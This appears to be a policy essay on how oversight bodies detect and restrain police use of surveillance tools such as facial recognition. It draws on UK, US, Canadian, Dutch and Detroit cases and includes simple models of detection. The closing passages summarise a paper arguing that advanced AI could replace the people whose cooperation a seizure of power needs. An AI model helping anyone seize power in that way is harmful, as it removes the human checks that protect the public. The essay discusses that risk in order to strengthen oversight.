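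Keaney asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity". More than three months later, the two were still in "ongoing dialogue", according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). On August 18, 2026, the ICO published the results of its audits of five forces in England and Wales. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO made 107 recommendations and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part. Among other things, the ICO wanted forces to check their systems for accuracy and bias and stop keeping images longer than necessary. Compliance was worse for searches of stored photographs than for live facial recognition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

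The Home Office had also asked the police inspectorate to examine the database searches, and the inspectorate reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes coverage in The Guardian, the inspectorate found that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries. It also found that in a few cases officers had relied too heavily on matches and taken inappropriate action. The police chiefs' council had said it was confident that its safeguards, including training and guidance, protected the public from the bias, but these findings considerably weaken that assurance.

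### Direct access

The table can't show whether direct access helps overseers find undisclosed tools, because none of the bodies that should have been notified had broad direct access. The best evidence comes from overseers with partial access. The Homeland Security inspector general found the missing inventory entries by using a list that outsiders could not see. Canada's review committee, which could read the intelligence service's files, learned how the service used metadata before the court did.

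EDPS inspectors could find faults in the systems Europol had declared, but they missed the Pressure Cooker. An overseer that can't see the whole network needs at least an independent list of what runs on it.

Access alone would not have revealed the bias in the British case either. An ICO inspector with a login to the Police National Database could have run many searches without seeing it. To measure the bias, a tester needs many photos of people whose identity, sex, age and ethnic group are already known, and must run enough searches to count the wrong matches for each group.

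### Technical staff

The ICO's audits were not designed for that kind of testing. When it released its first audit of police facial recognition, covering the South Wales and Gwent forces, ICO (2025) explained that its audits focus on governance and the use of personal information "rather than a detailed assessment of the technology". Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* reports that the ICO had agreed the scope with the two forces beforehand. An auditor working this way reads a force's impact assessments and training records, which can establish that the force has a policy on checking for bias but not whether the software is biased.

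In August 2025, the ICO published an audit that found a "high level of assurance" in South Wales and Gwent. Police chiefs had by then known about the bias in the national database for nearly a year. The audit may not have covered that database, so its finding was not necessarily wrong. Still, the case shows that a regulator can audit police use of a technology without knowing about the most important test of it.

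Testing a tool doesn't always require a national laboratory. Essex Police hired actors to walk past its live facial recognition cameras, so the testers knew who was on the watchlist and could count how often the software missed them. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause* reports that, at the force's usual threshold, the software recognized 50.7% of those people and very rarely misidentified anyone. It recognized men more often than women, and Black participants more often than those from other ethnic groups. The force had paused its live cameras over possible accuracy and bias problems before the ICO arrived to audit it. An overseer with a modest budget could commission a similar trial if the force let it use the equipment.

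Some problems can be found without technical skill. Officers in South Wales can photograph a person with a phone and search for a match. The regulator, the ICO, had given feedback on this practice during its pilot. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) describes how Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, used a freedom of information request to obtain the force's figures for 2025. Officers had scanned 257 adults and 14 children, two of them under ten. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of those scanned, compared with about 7% of the population and 11% of people arrested. Anyone with the force's records and a spreadsheet, including the ICO, could have found this disparity. Since officers choose whom to scan, the figures don't measure the software's accuracy. The force accepted that the figures raised concerns and said it was reviewing its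 approach.

Staff numbers limit how much these offices can do. New York's inspector general had already stopped trying to check every surveillance policy each year, and Cuffari's office had lost about an eighth of its staff. Europol's fundamental rights officer said he had no tools to assess how AI affects rights. None of these offices is likely to build its own testing laboratory soon, so sharing one among several overseers may be more realistic.

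### Purchasing, network and supplier records

New York's auditors learned details about the robot dog from purchase records that the police had not given them in writing. Suppliers issue invoices for an arm or a thermal camera because they want to be paid, whether or not anyone has updated the surveillance policy. But purchase records cannot reveal free trials, borrowed logins, loaned cameras or models that analysts have built themselves, which make up most of the table.

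Network records cover some of that gap. An agency's internet gateway normally logs which websites its computers contact. An overseer could check the log every month against a list of known face-search sites. The Australian Federal Police counted their staff's connections to two such sites, but the figures became public only because a journalist requested them. An overseer could have run the same check without suspecting any particular officer. It would miss personal phones, partner agencies' computers, alerts sent to officers through an outside app, as in New Orleans, and software running entirely inside the agency.

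Suppliers' records can also reveal undisclosed use. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated Clearview and the RCMP at the same time, and Clearview's records, which covered at least 19 RCMP accounts, showed far more searches than the force had reported. A regulator with authority over both the police and the company can compare what each reports, which is much harder for a police inspector general or a city council. But suppliers have their own reasons to keep quiet about customers, and a company based abroad may refuse to cooperate.

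### Staff who know

In nearly every case, somebody inside the agency knew about the tool long before the overseer did. The cases differed in where that person could take the information. Europol's data protection officer had a protected position and a duty to check, and his note reached the regulator through Europol's director within about six weeks. The Dutch army's lawyers took their objections to their superiors, who did not pass them on, and the ministry's data protection officer learned about the centre from the press. If the lawyers had been required to copy their advice to that officer, it would have arrived about eight months earlier.

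US immigration staff, or someone with access to their emails, went to a news site, and former Europol officials talked to reporters. None of the 12 tools is known to have come to light through a formal whistleblower channel to an overseer. Such channels may be weak, or staff may not trust them. Staff had some reason to be wary of Cuffari, given the misconduct finding against him over former employees. But overseers normally keep their informants secret, so an audit prompted by a tip may look routine from outside.

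A protected reporting channel also helps only if staff think something is wrong. Most of the officers who signed up for Clearview seem to have regarded it as a useful website, so they would have had little reason to report it, even to an overseer they trusted.

### Overseers who share what they know

Word of Clearview spread easily between police forces, which is how the Australian officers heard of it. Their regulators had no similar informal network, or at least none that alerted them before the press reports.

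The Canadian intelligence case is the clearest example of links between overseers working, but it depended on a judge reading another body's annual report. A formal duty to pass on legal concerns would have been more reliable. If the law had allowed it, the committee could have written to the judges itself when the service refused to inform the court.

Links between overseers would have helped less in the British case, because the known overseers seem to have been equally uninformed. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, responded to the published test results by asking that regulators get prompt access to such research in future. Such links help little unless at least one office has a source of information that the agency does not control.

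### How the chances combine

An example with invented numbers shows why independent sources matter so much. Suppose that in any year a staff member has a 20% chance of exposing a hidden tool, an overseer's network inspection has a 10% chance and a journalist has a 30% chance. If these chances are independent, the tool stays hidden only when all three miss it:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504

The tool therefore has about a 50% chance of going undetected for one year, 25% for two years and 13% for three. No single channel is very good at detecting undisclosed tools, but together they detect most of them fairly soon.

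The detection channels also affect whether the agency gives notice. In the earlier model, with a penalty of 20 units and no risk that the overseer would block the tool, the agency gave notice once the chance of detection passed 50%. The three channels together give a 49.6% chance of detection, so the agency still does very slightly better by staying silent. Adding another independent channel with only a 10% chance of detection would raise the total to about 55%, and the agency would then do better to give notice.

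The calculation fails if every channel relies on the agency's own disclosures. The three channels might instead be a privacy officer who reads screening forms, an auditor who samples the AI inventory and a legislator who reads the annual report. If the unit using the tool never files a form and the tool never appears in the inventory or the report, none of them can find it. Combining their usual success rates would wrongly suggest that the tool was likely to be found.

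Suppose half of all hidden tools leave no paperwork. The channels must then catch 40%, 20% and 60% of documented tools to keep their average success rates of 20%, 10% and 30%. The chance that a documented tool escapes all three is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 19%. Undocumented tools always escape, so on average about 60% of all hidden tools go undetected in the first year, and that share never falls below 50%, however long the overseers keep looking.

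| Time since first use | Still hidden, independent channels | Still hidden, channels that share the agency's paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 60% |
| 2 years | 25% | 52% |
| 3 years | 13% | 50% |

An overseer would struggle to notice the difference from experience, because each channel finds as many tools as before in the first year. In New Orleans, for example, the council's quarterly figures and the federally mandated audit both depended on detectives' request forms. Both missed the live alerts, and a third check based on those forms would have missed them too.

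The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published in November, proposes replacing several British overseers with one independent body that would take over and expand their functions. Webster supports the plan and thinks a single body would tidy up a "cluttered regulatory landscape". A merger could also stop each regulator from assuming that another is checking the software. But if one office replaced the three independent channels in the example, it would have to find about half of all hidden tools each year to match them. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster asks whether the new body's resources and expertise will match its responsibilities, a question the government has yet to answer.

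## What lets an oversight body stop a tool it has found

Any new British body would also need the power to act on what it found. In most of the earlier cases, the agency kept its tool after the overseer learned about it, or stopped using it for a reason unrelated to the oversight, as when Clearview left Canada.

| Overseer | Strongest power | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Government Accountability Office | Recommend | Asked 13 agencies to track outside face searches | 11 had done so nearly five years later |
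| Canada's privacy commissioner | Recommend | Advised the RCMP to stop using Clearview | The RCMP continued until Clearview left |
| New York's police inspector general | Recommend | Asked for a policy on each technology | Police refused until the council changed the law |
| Homeland Security inspector general | Recommend and tell Congress | Reported 11 refusals of access | No sign of restored access by late June 2026 |
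| Australia's information commissioner | Give binding orders | Ordered an independent assessment and training | Police staff visited other face-search sites in 2023 |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | Ban processing or order erasure | Ordered Europol to erase unsorted data | A new law let Europol keep data under certain conditions |
| Canada's Federal Court | Refuse warrants and set their terms | Ruled that keeping outsiders' metadata was illegal | The intelligence service halted access to the data |
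| Dutch defence minister | Order the army to stop | Suspended the army's data centre | The army later disbanded it |

Agencies were more willing to improve their training and paperwork than to give up a capability. Binding decisions against Europol and Canada's intelligence service both led legislators to change the law. Canada's parliament required the service to ask a court before keeping the kind of data at issue in its case, while the European law also let Europol keep data it already held.

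### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

An agency can decline advice with little consequence, as the RCMP did. Publishing the advice gives it more force, because someone with more authority may read it. Canada's intelligence service rejected a review committee's recommendation, then had to answer a judge who had read about it in the committee's annual report.

Control over money is stronger still, but only for tools the agency pays for. Detroit's police told BridgeDetroit, a local news site, that they had spent nothing on facial recognition since 2022. They still ran 102 searches in 2023. Michigan's state police let other agencies use their system, so cutting the city's facial recognition budget to zero would not have stopped the searches.

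A regulator can order an agency to delete data it already holds, while a budget cut leaves that data in place. However, regulators usually issue deletion orders after the agency has come to depend on the data, when the agency's supporters have the most reason to fight them.

Refusing a warrant affects only one search, but judges have wider influence because the agency must keep asking them for warrants. Canada's intelligence service stopped using the disputed data even though the judge had not ordered it to destroy any. Most facial recognition searches need no warrant, so judges rarely have this influence over them.

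The power to approve a tool before use is the strongest of the six, because the agency does not yet rely on the tool. Europol stopped work on its machine-learning models at this stage, although its regulator had only given advice. But as in the model described earlier, requiring approval can discourage agencies from notifying the oversight body.

Some cities now require new approval when a contract ends. Wheaton (2026), in *Grand Rapids announces new oversight rules for police license plate reader cameras*, reports that the Michigan city's commission must approve any expansion or renewal of the cameras. The commission therefore gets another vote without having to find a fault first. But police often use free tools without signing an agreement, which leaves the commission no renewal to vote on.

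Stopping a tool does not undo what police have already done with it. Milwaukee's police no longer use facial recognition, but cases that involved it are still in the courts, according to *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee’s criminal justice* (Blake, 2026). Detroit also had old cases, and a lawsuit forced it to deal with them.

### Detroit: a board that could have said no

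Detroit voters created the Board of Police Commissioners in 1974 and gave it its own investigators. The board's draft *Resolution for the Placement of a Moratorium* (2023) quotes the city charter, which requires the chief to run the department consistently with the board's policies. This gives the board more formal authority than most civilian overseers have.

Police nevertheless used facial recognition for nearly two years before the board approved a policy. They bought the software in 2017 under a $1 million contract that the city council approved. The first draft policy dates to January 18, 2019, according to *Policy Division Memorandum on Policy Recommendations for Facial Recognition 307.5*, a memo to the board from its staff (Hicks and White, 2019). Police withdrew that draft in June and sent a revised one in August that dropped live video scanning.

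Elected officials had voted on the purchase, so police did not hide it. But the council approved the contract while the board was responsible for the rules, and police started using the software before the board had set any. The department says in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that general technology policies guided its officers at the time of an early wrongful arrest.

Hicks and White wanted the board to be able to inspect the search logs on request and to be told of any violation within four hours. Cwiek (2019) reported that the ACLU and other groups wanted the board to wait until it had the information it had requested about past searches. The board approved a policy that September anyway. The policy limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, banned live scanning, and required weekly reports to the board.

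These rules did not reduce the number of searches or prevent another wrongful arrest. Police made 115 search requests in 2020 and 136 searches in 2021, the highest annual figure in Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*.

In February 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. A detective had submitted a still from a gas station video, and facial recognition software returned 73 candidates. Examiners chose Woodruff's picture, police put it in a photo lineup, and the victim picked her out. Using the picture in a lineup was almost bound to mislead the victim, because the software had searched for people who looked like the suspect.

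The weekly reports could not have alerted the board to Woodruff's arrest, because they counted searches and leads and had no column for arrests. Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2023), printed that June, listed 69 searches since January and no policy violations. This may have been accurate, since the chief, James White, later said that the search in Woodruff's case had followed the facial recognition policy and that the detective had broken other rules. White told the board that he had learned of the case only when Woodruff sued in August.

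On August 10, 2023, the Detroit Board of Police Commissioners rejected a one-year moratorium by five votes to three, with two abstentions (*Approved Minutes*, 2023). The draft resolution from that month would have gone further by withdrawing approval of the policy and commissioning an independent investigation.

White had argued for keeping the tool, crediting it in WXYZ's *Facial recognition technology in Detroit to remain in use after commissioners vote* with helping to solve 16 of the city's 161 homicides that year. By mid-October, the Detroit Police Department had run 36 searches in murder cases and obtained 37 possible matches for all crimes combined. White's figure is possible only if murder searches produced matches unusually often and nearly every match was right.

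### How much of the drop came from the lawsuits?

Detroit's police ran nine face recognition searches in 2025, down 91% from 2023. They attribute the drop to rules they adopted under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams. They had arrested Williams over a shop theft after a search falsely matched his face and an employee who had not seen the theft picked him from six photos.

The department's own reports show that the drop began before the settlement:

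| Period | Searches | Average per week | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 to June 25, 2023 | 69 | 2.7 | Woodruff's arrest |
| June 26 to October 15, 2023 | 23 | 1.4 | Woodruff's lawsuit, new lineup rules |
| October 16 to December 31, 2023 | 10 | 0.9 | |
| January 1 to February 25, 2024 | 6 | 0.8 | |
| February 26 to December 31, 2024 | 21 | 0.5 | Williams settlement in June, new policy in August |
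| January 1 to December 21, 2025 | 9 | 0.2 | Settlement in force |

The table's annual totals come from the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025), which lists 27 searches in 2024, one fewer than police later told BridgeDetroit. The department reported six searches for the first eight weeks of 2024. That weekly average was already more than 70% below that of early 2023, so the settlement can explain only the later part of the drop.

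Woodruff's lawsuit is the most likely cause of the earlier part of the fall in searches. Within about a week of the suit, White banned pictures found by facial recognition from photo lineups. He also required officers to show witnesses one photo at a time, and supervisors to check for independent evidence before any lineup. These rules made a match much less useful to a detective in a hurry. It's impossible to tell from the figures whether searches had already started falling in July, before she sued. A drop in violent crime might also have contributed, but it could hardly explain a 90% fall in searches over two years.

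The board contributed less. It had required the weekly reports that were the only way to measure the drop, and in May 2024 it approved the policy that the settlement then protected. But it accepted police assurances when it could have stopped the searches.

Police say the count of nine includes searches that the state police run for them, but when BridgeDetroit asked the state police for their own figures, it received a bill for $1,000. Only one of the nine searches produced a lead, compared with 40 possible matches from 102 searches in 2023. The difference may reflect a stricter definition, because two examiners and a supervisor must now sign off on anything police call a lead.

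The restrictions also apply to only one technology. In April 2025 Detroit had 566 fixed or portable licence-plate readers and another 55 on vehicles.

### Why the settlement had more effect than the board's policy

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) lets the court enforce the settlement for four years. Until June 2028, police may not weaken the new protections, even with the board's approval. They must also inform a second body, the ACLU of Michigan, by sending it any change they propose. If police break the agreement, Williams can ask the judge to enforce it, and neither the chief nor the board can overrule the judge.

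The settlement also gave police 180 days to audit every arrest and arrest warrant that had followed a facial recognition lead since February 2017. If they found a case without independent evidence, they had to tell the prosecutor, who could then pass the information to the defence (ACLU, 2024). Police have since completed the audit, but a spokesperson could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings. The settlement did not require them to publish one.

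Deadlines work best when missing them has an automatic consequence. The two US agencies that had not begun tracking their staff's face searches on outside systems by March 2026 had faced no penalty for the delay. Los Angeles police kept their borrowed cameras long after the six-month agreement ran out.

Penalties for silence are the rarest of these protections. Detroit's policy makes misuse of facial recognition grounds for dismissal, but the city's Board of Police Commissioners has little recourse when police don't answer it. The board's list of unanswered requests (Detroit Board of Police Commissioners, 2023) includes one from that spring about arrests of officers. A reply in August left out an arrested officer's current duty status. None of the earlier cases shows an official losing a job for failing to notify an overseer. Sweden fined its police over Clearview, but a fine on a public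 body comes out of public money and may not affect the person who stayed silent. Automatically shutting down any undeclared tool, as in the earlier model, would be a better penalty.

Security of tenure matters most to overseers who have to oppose the government that employs them. The 2025 removals of US inspectors general show that a notice requirement alone gives them little protection. The Canadian judge who ruled against the intelligence service faced no comparable risk of removal. But tenure helps only if the overseer is willing to act, and the Homeland Security inspector general kept his job without regaining access to his databases.

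The evidence on separate budgets is thinner. Homeland Security could move to lay off its civil rights staff more easily because it controlled their office's funds. But an office with its own budget line can still be too small, and a government shutdown also stops its funding.

Direct access to body-camera video may matter more than any of these, and Detroit's board recently lost it. Since May 2026 its investigators have been unable to pull the footage themselves, and police can edit it and decide what is relevant, according to Vincent and Corey (2026) in *Is Detroit's police oversight board losing its power?*. One commissioner, Victoria Camille, is circulating a petition to restore access. Although the board has a charter and half a century of history, it now has much the same complaint as the Homeland Security inspector general.

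### The case against stronger checks

Delay is the most serious objection, because people can die while an agency waits. The Australian officers who tried Clearview were looking for abused children, and the Dutch army's first reports covered intensive-care beds during a pandemic. An agency that had to wait two months for an opinion in cases like these would be right to complain.

The usual solution is to allow emergency use at once and set a fixed deadline for review. An agency might have to notify its overseer within three days and stop after 60 days unless the overseer agreed to an extension. Under that rule, the Dutch centre could have produced all its early hospital reports but would have needed permission to continue after May 18, 2020. The official inquiry thought the army should have stopped by June. Someone outside the agency has to decide on the extension, or the agency can keep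 declaring the same emergency.

Agencies also argue that disclosure helps criminals avoid detection. That is a fair reason not to publish how a tool works, but a poor reason to keep it from an overseer with a security clearance. Canada's Federal Court, for example, hears warrant applications in secret. Some information can even be published without harm, such as Detroit's weekly totals, which contain nothing that would help a suspect.

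Stricter rules may let some offenders escape. The state police say that a ban on facial recognition would force examiners to compare images by hand, making investigations slow and costly. Detroit's police keep no figures on how often searches have led to arrests or convictions, so neither supporters of the new rules nor White's successors can show whether the searches lost to those rules would have helped solve cases.

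The staff time needed for review depends on how often an agency uses the tool. Having two people besides the first examiner check each lead takes very little time in Detroit, which runs nine searches a year. British police run about 25,000 searches a month on their national database, and at the lower threshold 56% of searches returned a possible match. If two extra reviewers spent ten minutes each on 14,000 results, the work would take about 4,700 hours a month, or roughly 30 full-time staff. That would be expensive but not unreasonable for a national system, and a higher threshold would reduce the work.

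Critics of duplicated review have the stronger argument in some cases. A US agency may have to describe the same app in five documents, and reviewers who all rely on the agency's description add little to one another's work. If the agency filed one description for all of them, some reviewers could check network logs and supplier records instead.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Members of Congress have mostly proposed bans. *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (IANS, 2026) reports that Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats want to prohibit federal agencies from using facial recognition and other biometric surveillance. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) adds that the bill would make federal grants to states conditional on similar state bans. Had the bill been law, it would have prevented immigration agents from using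 Mobile Fortify, regardless of what their privacy officers had signed. It would also block uses that many people would accept, such as identifying a dead person found in a park.

*Tlaib introduces bill to ban federal funds for surveillance tech* (Jackson, 2026) describes another bill from Rashida Tlaib, the Michigan Democrat who sponsored the facial recognition bill. The funding ban would address grant-funded tools like those in Seattle and San Diego, but would do less about Detroit's borrowed searches.

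Progressives and Republicans have introduced competing bills to rein in plate-reading cameras like those made by Flock (Ludwig, 2026, *Progressives and Republicans Introduce Competing Bills to Rein In Flock Cameras*). The bills' wording will matter, because police can also switch on plate reading in cameras they already have, as in Los Angeles.

Bans don't help with the tools that remain legal. For those, the public still depends on disclosures such as the federal AI inventory, whose limits Levinson-Waldman and Stafford criticized. Several oversight bodies and researchers have proposed more targeted remedies:

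| Proposal | Failure it would address | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles inspector general: the police commission approves every supplier agreement, even a free one | Clearview trials, lent cameras | Tools that staff build themselves |
| New York inspector general: police hand over new surveillance contracts every quarter | Devices hidden inside broad policies | Tools without contracts |
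| Georgetown Law: a separate office detects and discloses misuse of government data systems | Databases closed to the Homeland Security inspector general | Misuse in systems it can't enter either |
| British government: one regulator for police biometrics | Several overseers unaware that software was biased | Errors that a second regulator might have caught |

The Los Angeles proposal looks the most useful for its cost because it would require no new office. Georgetown Law's proposal is more ambitious, but the new office it calls for would need a stronger right to records than inspectors general have. Otherwise, agencies could refuse its requests for records in the same way.

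*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, and that in the longer term advanced AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse. Among other measures, it recommends that governments build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and buy military AI from several suppliers.

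None of the agencies described here was attempting anything of the kind, but their overseers often depended on insiders who knew about a tool and told someone, such as Europol's data protection officer and whoever leaked the immigration emails. If software did more of the work of analysts and agents, fewer people would be able to object or call a reporter. Technical staff in the legislature could find out some of what those insiders would have known, provided that the agency kept detailed logs and let them search the logs directly. Buying from several suppliers would help less with undisclosed use, although each supplier would hold its own records, as Clearview did when the RCMP miscounted its searches.
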